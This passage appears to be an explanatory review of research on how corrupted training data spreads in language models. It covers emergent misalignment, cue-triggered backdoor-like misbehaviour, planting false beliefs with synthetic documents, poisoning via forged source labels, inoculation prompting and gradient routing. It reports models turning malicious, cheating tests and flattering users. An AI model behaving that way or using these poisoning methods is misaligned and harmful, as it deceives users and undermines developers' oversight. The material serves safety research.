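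These misaligned answers are usually coherent, so a test for gibberish would miss the problem. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, cite a related study in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers were coherent.

In a control version of the original experiment, the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Models trained on those examples seemed to behave normally elsewhere, so insecure code alone did not explain the change. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples and found that the innocent explanation limited the spread without preventing it, because the model misbehaved when a question contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational.

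Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the effect was limited to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, car maintenance, maths and science. Each question came with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it misaligned on a separate set of 44 prompts, while training it on correct answers did not. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, one model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money as quick ways to get cash.

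The subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than the obvious ones. This may be partly because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent instead of misaligned. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but it didn't appear with insecure code until 75% of the code was insecure.

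Even data that looks harmless can have this effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, that also made models misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both the most downvoted and the most upvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the upvoted ones caused less. Some of the damage may therefore come from fine-tuning overwriting earlier safety training, regardless of what the new examples teach. The same paper mentions weird generalization, Betley and colleagues' term for narrow behaviour in fine-tuning data turning into broader behaviour.

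### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Mixing bad examples with good ones can make the misbehaviour depend on context. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe dishes without fish. When a user said they were bored on a road trip, the model never gave a misaligned answer. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, when the questions were unrelated to the sea.

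The researchers got a stronger effect by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked general questions, with or without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Without the instruction, up to 90% insecure code | With the instruction, 20% insecure code | With the instruction, 90% insecure code |
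|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained under the Python instruction when only 5% of the examples were insecure code. It also remained in models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations.

This is a form of isolation by context, but it confines the damage less neatly than a backdoor does. The bad examples were about fish recipes or code, but the cue brought out behaviour on other subjects that was worse than anything in those examples. Nobody had chosen the cue as a trigger, so a developer could create such a weakness by accident.

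### Inferring the kind of writer

One explanation is that a model infers what kind of writer produced its training text. A rough calculation with Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the writer is malicious rather than careless. Suppose also that a careless writer leaves a security flaw in 10% of answers and a malicious one in all of them. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds by 10, so they are even after three flawed answers and 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice after six. A malicious writer would also give bad advice about money, so the model's answers change on that subject too.

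When a user asks for insecure code, a well-meaning writer is as likely to supply it as a malicious one. Each example therefore leaves the odds that the writer is malicious unchanged, which fits the result of the teaching version.

A generally malicious writer and one who is malicious only about code would be equally likely to give the flawed answers, so the examples don't change the relative odds of the two that were set in pretraining. If web text contains many generally malicious writers and few who sabotage only code, the broader explanation remains more likely. A neural network doesn't explicitly calculate these odds, but training could have a similar result if it strengthened a general pattern the model already had.

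Wang and colleagues looked for such a pattern with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal values. Researchers can steer the model by adding or subtracting some of that direction while it is writing, then see how its answers change.

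The researchers used the autoencoder to extract 2.1 million features from GPT-4o, then compared how active each was before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They picked 1,000 features, mainly by how much their activity had risen, and steered the model with each one. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. In pretraining text, the strongest of these was active mainly on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

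The same feature was more active in all the misaligned models, whether they had learned from bad code or from bad advice about health or cars. A single internal feature can therefore affect answers on many subjects. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, before the ordinary tests detected any misalignment.

Wang and colleagues found further support in an experiment with o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, so the model learned from scores rather than from examples by a malicious writer. It still became misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

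*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin of persona features linked to emergent misalignment in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Ordinary fiction may therefore supply the character that a few thousand bad examples later bring out, although the search does not show what removing those stories would do.

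### Why the narrow lesson is harder to learn

Anna Soligo and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to give bad advice without becoming bad in general. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), they looked for such narrow solutions by adding a term to the loss based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. This term can penalise a model for changing its answers outside the chosen subject. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report that the general solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one, as judged by its efficiency and stability. So a narrow solution is possible, but ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to find it.

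The same researchers tried to reach a narrower solution by changing only how the training step size varied over time. They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice under several schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice at least as well but did less damage elsewhere. The differences between runs shrank as they tested the models on more questions, and no schedule was clearly better. They did not change the loss or the data, so they tested only one way to find a narrow solution.

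### How far the damage reaches

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is not universal and that the training data predict where it will appear. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar a model's internal activity on each of 822 test prompts was to its activity on the planned training data. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data drew the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. A value of −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose. The researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which smooths out variation, so distance probably predicts the harmfulness of a single answer less well.

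The format of the examples also mattered. Bad medical advice did much more damage when written as a conversation than as a computer function containing the same claims. Across the models and datasets tested, an unfavourable format reduced the effect by 52.5% on average.

These results suggest that misaligned models don't all adopt the same evil persona. In one version of Olmo, training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice produced similar directions associated with misalignment, but training on insecure code produced a direction almost unrelated to those two. The model trained on medical advice had a misalignment rate of 4.5%, which rose to 15.3% when the insecure-code direction was removed and fell to 1.3% when its own direction was removed instead.

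Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. In the instructed models, distance from the training data had almost no relation to harm on average. But results varied greatly across the four models, and in Olmo the correlation was as strong for the instructed model as for the fine-tuned one. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the persona account. The two accounts are also compatible, since fine-tuning could strengthen a persona mainly for inputs that resemble the training examples.

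Some reports of quick recovery may depend on superficial features of the data. Wang and colleagues brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal in 35 small training steps on correct code or correct health advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly fast recovery in its first experiments, but traces most of it to differences in length between the good and bad answers. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This result and the cued misbehaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found are reasons to doubt any repair that passes only one kind of test.

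### When a false fact enters other reasoning

A false fact can also spread by affecting a model's conclusions about related subjects. In *Layer of Truth*, continued training flipped the answers to simple questions, but a model may repeat a flipped answer without using it elsewhere. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply such changes go.

Researchers planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. For each fact, they described in detail a world where it was true and had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, and without a tag at the start of each false document, the model tended to mention the planted fact in answers to unrelated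 questions.

One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then judged whether the answers fitted the false temperature or the true one. Across the 24 facts, the planted beliefs often influenced all three kinds of task. Most also persisted after a warning that the model had learned something false, and after a debate with another model that pointed out contradictions.

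Longer reasoning did not help much. The reasoning of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters sometimes included the usual advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F. So a model can reason in an orderly way from a false premise without exposing it.

Models accepted plausible falsehoods much more fully than blatant ones. Invented events dated after the end of the model's training data were easy to plant because nothing in the data contradicted them. The model also accepted false accounts of earlier events and subtle technical errors, such as a claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. By contrast, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law only partly absorbed this blatant falsehood, and so contradicted itself. It used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

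The probability that the original model gave to the false answer partly predicted which facts would take hold, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

Documents taught the model the false fact more effectively when they agreed with one another and stated it directly. Citing famous institutions to make them seem authoritative made no difference. Varying the documents had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the false fact influence related reasoning much more. Repeating one paragraph thousands of times may therefore teach a model to recite a claim without making much use of it.

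False beliefs usually emerged after a finished model was trained further on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about one claim. That is 1 to 5 million tokens, or as much text as 8 to 38 ordinary books.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a model stores planted falsehoods differently from genuine knowledge. They planted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller Llama model and trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal values. It detected most of the false facts, but missed all the invented events dated after the training data ends and three of the five dated before. Implausible claims therefore leave a trace that a developer might use to find them. The trace does not prove that the model disbelieves them, since the false documents also used more words expressing surprise than ordinary text.

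### Random errors and coherent errors

If corruption spreads because a model infers a particular kind of writer from its training text, nonsense should spread less when its errors are unrelated than when they fit together. Random bytes give no evidence about whether an adviser is malicious, for example, but a consistent set of false claims can all come from one writer with a mistaken theory.

But errors can suggest a consistent writer without sharing a theory. Wang and colleagues used wrong answers to thousands of separate questions, and no single false rule connected them. The assistant gave bad advice in all of them, and this was enough to make the model misaligned.

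Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared random and coherent errors directly. Each of 5,000 maths problems appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov then measured the correct answer's share of the probability:

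share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer))

A model that only reproduced the proportions in its training text would score 50% on either corpus. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% after training on random errors and 48.8% after training on coherent ones. The second score was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. So the model modestly favored the truth over random errors, but not over a consistent false rule. Smaller models didn't favor the truth in either case.

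The correct answer's probability should be compared with the combined probability of all the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and splits the rest evenly among 12 possible errors. Each error gets about 0.04, so the correct answer is far more likely than any one of them, even though the model is as likely to be wrong as right. An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper relied on comparisons with individual errors, and Krestnikov has since withdrawn several of its claims.

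Another experiment used larger models and added a third kind of error, in which the wrong answer depended on one digit of the problem. The model could therefore learn to predict which error would appear. The table gives the correct answer's share.

| Errors in the training text | 418 million parameters | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
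| Predictable from one digit | 44.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 98.1% | 99.0% |

In a model of similar size to the smallest, the correct answer was still more probable than the particular error planted for each problem, so the low share for predictable errors does not mean that the models gave those errors a higher probability. Among the coherent errors, one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a calculation. It left the correct answer with 55.6%, so consistency does not fully determine the result.

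When solutions following a false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, a model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20 it did so in 90%. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", and the models showed no preference for the originals.

These experiments tested whether false maths displaced correct maths and false names displaced real ones. Krestnikov did not ask the models about unrelated subjects, and Wang and colleagues did not compare random errors with coherent ones. That random gibberish would be less likely than consistent falsehoods to change a model's general character is therefore an inference. It is harder to make for a campaign that publishes faulty code, because varied bugs that look accidental resemble Krestnikov's random errors, while code that always betrays the user's trust resembles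 the examples that made GPT-4o misaligned.

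## Teaching a model to tell sources apart

Krestnikov's models learned a consistent false rule about as readily as the correct one, and nothing in their training text indicated which solutions to trust. A developer can add that information with a source label, a marker on a training document that indicates where the text came from or how good it is. The model then learns to predict p(text given source label), so it can learn what an unreliable site publishes without becoming more likely to write the same thing under a reliable site's label. As in a backdoor, the corrupted part is isolated by context, but here the developer chooses the cue.

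### One false claim under two labels

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences that begin "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is". The false ending "visible" appears in 9 of the 900 sentences from an encyclopedia and 80 of the 100 from a trivia site. If each document starts with the name of its source, the loss is lowest when the model gives "visible" a probability of 1% in encyclopedia documents and 80% in trivia site documents.

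| Label before the sentence | Best probability for "visible" |
|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 9 ÷ 900 = 1% |
| Trivia site | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |
| None | 89 ÷ 1,000 = 8.9% |

The last row assumes that the model has also trained on the same text without labels. It then has to average over the sources that the text might come from:

p(visible) = p(encyclopedia) × 0.01 + p(trivia site) × 0.80

Without other evidence, the trivia site has a probability of 0.1 and the other source 0.9, so the probability of the false answer is 8.9%. The wording of a question is also evidence about the source. If a user writes in a chatty style that is nine times as common on the trivia site, the two sources become equally likely, and the probability of the false answer rises to about 40%.

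A developer could avoid this by putting the encyclopedia's label in front of every question. The probability would then fall to 1%, the encyclopedia's own error rate, but no lower. If every training document had a label, the training loss would not determine what the model should predict for text without a label.

### Junk biographies and stored facts

A label can also reduce the harm that junk does to the rest of a model's knowledge. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. Almost all of these facts were chosen at random, so a model could learn them only by storing them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that models that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits of information per parameter, and those that saw it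 100 times stored about 1.

They then made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk, using biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people. The pool was so large that most of these people never appeared. In a run with 200,000 useful people, for example, each junk person appeared 0.2 times on average. The junk was grammatical but had nothing worth learning, like web pages listing the serial numbers of random products.

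The table shows how much useful knowledge the models stored per parameter, relative to models that saw each useful fact 100 times with no junk.

| Training text | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| 7/8 junk | 100 | as little as 1/20 |
| 7/8 junk | 300 | about 1/3 |
| 7/8 junk | 600 | about 2/3 |
| 7/8 junk | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| 7/8 junk, useful text marked | 100 | about 1/2 |
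| 7/8 junk, useful text marked | 300 | about the same |

Each biography held about 48 bits, not counting the name. At 1 bit per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters could store facts about roughly 210,000 people. A twentyfold loss would reduce that to about 10,000, and a twofold loss to about 105,000.

The mark was a single special token at the start of every useful biography. The paper's abstract attributes the benefit to domain names such as wikipedia.org, but that extrapolates from this experiment. A developer who marks only the useful documents must already know which ones they are. If every document carried its domain name instead, the model would have to learn which sites are useful, and Allen-Zhu and Li expect that it could.

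A model can recognise gibberish from its opening tokens, but the junk biographies began just like the useful ones. The special token gave the model a way to tell them apart. This plausibly helped because the model could then learn to treat unmarked biographies as unpredictable, with less disturbance to the parameters that stored the useful facts.

When the researchers instead drew the junk from only 1,000 people, so that the same facts kept recurring, the models learned the useful facts as well as they did without junk. Someone trying to waste a model's capacity would therefore do better to keep adding new trivia than to repeat the same page. The junk never contradicted the useful biographies, so the experiments don't show whether labels would also help against false claims about the same people. Allen-Zhu and Li call the special token a backup strategy for when a developer can't easily improve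 the data.

### Source names in recent pretraining

A later method, described in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), trains on ordinary web pages and places the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of pretraining. The last 10% leaves out the domain names, because models trained only on documents with them performed worse when used without them.

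In the Great Wall example, training on the whole corpus without labels in that last stage would push the model's unlabelled answer towards the 8.9% mixture. A developer more worried about falsehoods than about efficiency could restrict the stage to trusted sources, so that the model learned to answer unlabelled questions as those sources do. This follows from how the loss works, but the researchers used standard data for that stage.

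Labels can also make a model worse at inferring a text's source on its own. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this on artificial text generated by context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of symbols. Labels in pretraining improved results when the prompt was long enough for the model to infer the kind of text. On short prompts, models trained with labels were worse at inferring this, and their performance could suffer. Many questions to chatbots are short, so a model that relied on labels might have trouble separating sources when answering them.

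*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers put a readable description before each training example, giving its content type (such as code, book, paper or web), language, domain and source. At first, the model was trained to predict both the description and the text. Later the developers left the description out of the loss, hypothesizing that the model had already learned to use it. They wanted to make pretraining more efficient, since the next token is easier to predict when the text is labeled as, for example, a Chinese research paper. A book of nonsense would have the same content type as any other book, so only the more specific labels could distinguish it.

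None of these experiments planted falsehoods to see whether labels would contain them.

### Learning which source to believe

So far, the label has to be in the prompt to have its full effect. It would be more useful if a model learned from experience that a source was reliable, then absorbed its new claims more fully. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) found a small effect of this kind in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

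The researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing each person's name with a meaningless alias. Some training examples were definitions that began with one of two tags. For example, a tag followed by "xyz Cleopatra" meant that xyz was Cleopatra. Other examples were questions and answers about the aliases, such as a question about what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". The tags were random strings of six characters, so neither one indicated before training that it was more trustworthy.

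In the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. An unreliable definition might say that an alias referred to Socrates, while the answers described someone who had lived in the UK. In the second stage, the model trained only on new definitions. A third had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable one, and a third had a tag the model had not seen before. The researchers then asked it questions about the new people, without any tags.

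The model answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had the reliable tag. The new definitions were equally accurate under both original tags, and the model fitted both equally well during training, so the difference had to come from what it had learned in the first stage. The researchers call the effect small but significant. They repeated the main experiment 20 times with different random choices. The effect also appeared in an image classifier and in other language models. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

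One explanation is that learning a definition with the reliable tag also improves the model's answers about the same person. After the first stage, the gradient from such a definition was more similar to the gradient from the correct answers, so both pushed the parameters in more similar directions. The researchers measured this similarity directly, but they don't know what causes it.

The effect was also fragile. It depended on the order of the words in a definition. When the model was asked directly who an alias was, the effect appeared only if the definition ended with the person's name. The researchers could not explain why, on one such question, the model did better with definitions under the unfamiliar tag than with those under the reliable one. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag.

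Trust in a source can also help a poisoner. In another experiment, the researchers made the trusted tag right for only 95% of people. The model still absorbed that tag's false definitions more than it absorbed true definitions from the distrusted tag, even though the answers in the training data contradicted the false ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a common conspiracy theory could appear reliable in the same way, because so much other text agrees with it. They used only toy datasets, so their experiments don't show that a large model treats newspapers or publishers like this.

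### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

A label can describe what is wrong with a text instead of where it came from. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. Two groups published the idea in October 2025.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated it with maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. To teach a model to use capitals but not Spanish, they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, then tested the model on ordinary prompts. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model under a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, with and without "Be concise" added.

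| Instruction during training | English in capitals, standard | English in capitals, concise | Spanish without capitals, standard | Spanish without capitals, concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Speak Spanish | 35% | 75% | 4% | 0% |
| Use capitals | 0% | 0% | 100% | 96% |

The model never saw an answer in capitalised English during this training, but it often produced one when the instruction had explained the Spanish. The result also depends heavily on the test prompt, as the gap between 35% and 75% shows.

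Tan and colleagues also tested a mixture of answers, half in Spanish and half in French, which is closer to a partly poisoned corpus. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 answered new prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the instruction to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

A likely reason is that an instruction makes the unwanted text less surprising. Training raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.001 in an ordinary answer and 0.9 after an instruction to speak Spanish. With the instruction, 1 − p falls from 0.999 to 0.1, so training on that word does much less to change how the model answers in general.

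An experiment with invented characters supports this account. The researchers first taught a model that a character called Alice spoke German, then trained it on German answers under the instruction "You are Alice". When playing a second character, Bob, the model still spoke Spanish, as it had learned earlier. When the researchers skipped the first step, the model spoke German as Bob too, even though the training still included the instruction "You are Alice".

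The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated misaligned answers in three settings, one of them insecure code. But the models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent. Inoculation limited the bad examples' effect on other answers without isolating the faulty code, perhaps because the instruction was about malice and didn't mention code.

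Tan and colleagues tested this on a backdoor by mixing 6,000 insecure code examples containing a trigger with 6,000 secure ones without it. During training, they told the model that it was evil only when the user's message contained "an unusual token". This greatly weakened the trigger's effect, even though the instruction did not specify the token or identify the poisoned examples. Instructions that did not mention any trigger worked much less well, so a developer would have to suspect a backdoor and guess roughly what it did.

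### Where inoculation fails

A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tested four other kinds of flawed data. In one, every coding answer returned the value that the visible test expected instead of solving the problem. The researchers added instructions that asked for this kind of cheating. With two of the four instructions, a Qwen model trained only on cheating answers wrote more correct programs than it had before training. It may have learned good syntax from the examples without making a habit of cheating.

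Another training dataset created a false association by pairing every restaurant review that mentioned ambience with a high score and every other review with a low one. The researchers then tested a Llama model on reviews where the pattern was reversed. The best inoculation instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false association. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

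Whether the method worked could depend on the wording of the instruction. With a dataset that trained a model to agree with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". With a dataset of toxic replies from Reddit, four of five instructions reduced toxicity, but the fifth, which was to give a reply that would trigger a moderation system, did not.

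Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing instructions by measuring how strongly each one produces the unwanted behaviour before training. Across four comparisons, the correlation between this measure and the instruction's later effectiveness ranged from 0.57 to 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. The method failed for the Qwen model in the coding experiment. None of the instructions made that model cheat before training, yet some still protected it, so surprise at the start of training can't be the whole explanation.

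A developer might also add the instruction to good examples by mistake. Wichers and colleagues tested this and found no significant loss of performance on the tasks themselves. But a model trained on clean Reddit data with an inoculation instruction became worse at following instructions in general.

The model can also still produce the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation with insecure code, answers in the persona of Hitler, and obvious lies. The models behaved normally on standard questions, but the inoculation instruction brought out misaligned answers. So did harmless instructions with a similar form, and even some with the opposite meaning. With the obvious lies, using training answers that came from the model itself or included written reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

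### Keeping bad text so that a model can recognise it

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to keep some bad material in the training data, though a developer might prefer to filter it out if labels leave it in the model. The researchers pretrained versions of Olmo with 1 billion parameters on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the models more toxic initially but made the toxicity easier to remove later.

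To explain this, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* examines how the models represented toxicity internally. It reports that toxicity became less entangled with other features as the share of toxic text rose. A developer can weaken a concept by subtracting its direction from the model's internal values, as Wang and colleagues did with the toxic persona feature. This does little harm if the direction has little in common with those of other concepts. For example, if all directions have length 1 and toxicity has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a useful concept, subtracting one unit of toxicity also removes half a unit of the useful concept. At a similarity of 0.1, it removes only a tenth of a unit.

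After this kind of correction, the models trained on some toxic text balanced low toxicity and general ability better on two tests of toxic output. A developer who released the model without the correction would get only the increase in toxicity.

Filtering has drawbacks too. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports on 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, each pretrained on data selected in different ways. Quality and toxicity filters traded off scores on standard benchmarks against the risk of toxic output, and no single filter was best for every purpose. A filter also discards any good text it misjudges, whereas a model can still learn from text that has been mislabeled.

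There is less reason to keep most poison in training data than to keep toxic text. Toxic writing has recognisable features, and a chatbot needs to understand insults to moderate a discussion or respond to an abusive message. Random bytes don't offer this benefit. Training on false claims might help a model recognise and rebut them, but the claims are unlikely to share a single direction in the model's internal values that a developer could subtract. When Slocum and colleagues trained a classifier to detect planted facts from a model's internal values, it missed many of the plausible ones. So although Li and colleagues' result is good evidence about toxicity, it is a poor reason to let known gibberish or medical falsehoods into a corpus.

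### Missing and forged labels

Source labels take almost no work to add when a crawler already records each page's address. But an address identifies the site, not who wrote the text on it. The planted comments in Graf and colleagues' experiments would have had the same label as the articles above them. Text that someone adds to Wikipedia, or publishes on an expired domain they bought, would also get that site's label.

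In the Great Wall example, suppose an attacker adds 100 false sentences to encyclopedia pages. The probability of the false answer under the trusted label rises from 1% to

(9 + 100) ÷ (900 + 100) = 10.9%

The developer has been putting the label in front of every question to get better answers, but it now makes the answers worse. Giving comments and recent edits their own labels would help if the developer could separate them from the rest of the page.

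When the source is unknown, a developer could use a quality score as the label, or leave the model to infer the source from the writing. False text can fool either method. A quality classifier can give a good label to a confident falsehood, and a propaganda site posing as a think tank copies the style of a real one. A model trained on labels could absorb such text more fully than one trained without them, as happened when false definitions carried the trusted tag in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' work.

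Even with accurate labels, the false answer stays at 80% when the label is the trivia site's name. A company that hosts a chatbot can stop users from setting the label directly, but anyone who downloads an open model can type any label. Users may not need the exact label either, since prompts that only resembled the inoculation instruction brought back the misbehaviour. Tan and colleagues distinguish inoculation from unlearning because what the model learned from the bad examples can still leak into its answers.

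## Confining corrupted material to removable parts of the network

Labeling training text by source still leaves what the model learned from corrupted text in its parameters. If training stored that material in one known part of the network, deleting that part would remove it for every prompt. Researchers have tested this kind of isolation mainly on hazardous knowledge and cheating, so most of what follows about poison is inference.

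### How gradient routing works

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. Instead of letting every document change every parameter, the developer decides which parameters each piece of training data may change. A simple version has five steps:

1. Reserve a small set of parameters. The rest form the main part of the network.
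2. Label some of the unwanted text.
3. Run the whole network on a batch of text and compute the loss and gradient as usual.
4. If the batch has the label, set the gradient to zero for the main part, so that only the reserved parameters change.
5. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

The model also has to work once the reserved part is removed. Developers therefore switch that part off while the model trains on some of the clean text, so the main part learns to predict clean text without it.

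Some networks have separate modules for different subjects, but someone or something has to choose the right module whenever the model runs. Cloud and colleagues point out that gradient routing needs no such choice after training. It also works with many network designs.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a variant called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, then tried to remove its knowledge of biology.

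Their model was a transformer, the standard type of language model. Each of its 16 layers had 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and 4,096 hidden units, which process each token separately. The researchers reserved one attention head and 64 hidden units in every layer for biology. Nearly everything else belonged to the main part, including the embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each token. The two parts shared only the small normalisation settings, which keep internal values in a suitable range.

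A classifier run by Wikipedia supplied the labels, classifying articles that contained about 3.7% of the tokens as biology. The researchers marked a random tenth of the other articles as clean and left the rest unlabelled.

| Training text | What the researchers switched off | Parameters that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Gradients for the main part | Reserved |
| Marked as clean | The reserved part | Main |
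| Unlabelled | Nothing | Both |

Two filtered models served as comparisons. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which contain a lot of biology. All the models trained with the same amount of computing power.

To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much less computing power an ordinary model would have needed to reach each one. A penalty of 38%, for example, means that an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 38% less computing power.

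| Test articles | Gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95–96% | 95–96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General subjects | 5% | −10% | −15% |

Gradient masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. But it made the model 5% worse on general subjects (the paper also gives 6%), while both filters made it better. The filtered models were trained on more text about other subjects in place of the biology text.

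*Gradient Routing* used an earlier variant that blocked the gradient on its way back through the network, which also distorted the updates to other parameters. A model trained that way on the Wikipedia text performed about as well as the weakly filtered model had after a fifth of its training. Shilov and colleagues avoided the distortion by computing all the gradients normally and discarding the unwanted ones just before the update.

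They then tested whether the biology was gone by training the models on a mixture of biology and other text. The model with the part deleted needed 92 million biology tokens to match the biology loss of an ordinary model. The strictly filtered model needed the same amount, and the weakly filtered one needed 85 million. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone RMU, an unlearning method, needed only 13 million.

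A model that is worse in general might also relearn more slowly, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss as the masked model. The masked model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, though, so it may have lost some of the knowledge only superficially.

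### When many labels are missing

Shilov and colleagues tested what happens when some of the unwanted text is not labelled. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the unwanted material, and withheld the label from a growing share of the Spanish stories. Both languages could change the embeddings in this experiment, because Spanish uses many tokens that the English stories lack.

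With filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly when even a few stories got through. With gradient masking, it improved much more slowly. The researchers measured this as leakage:

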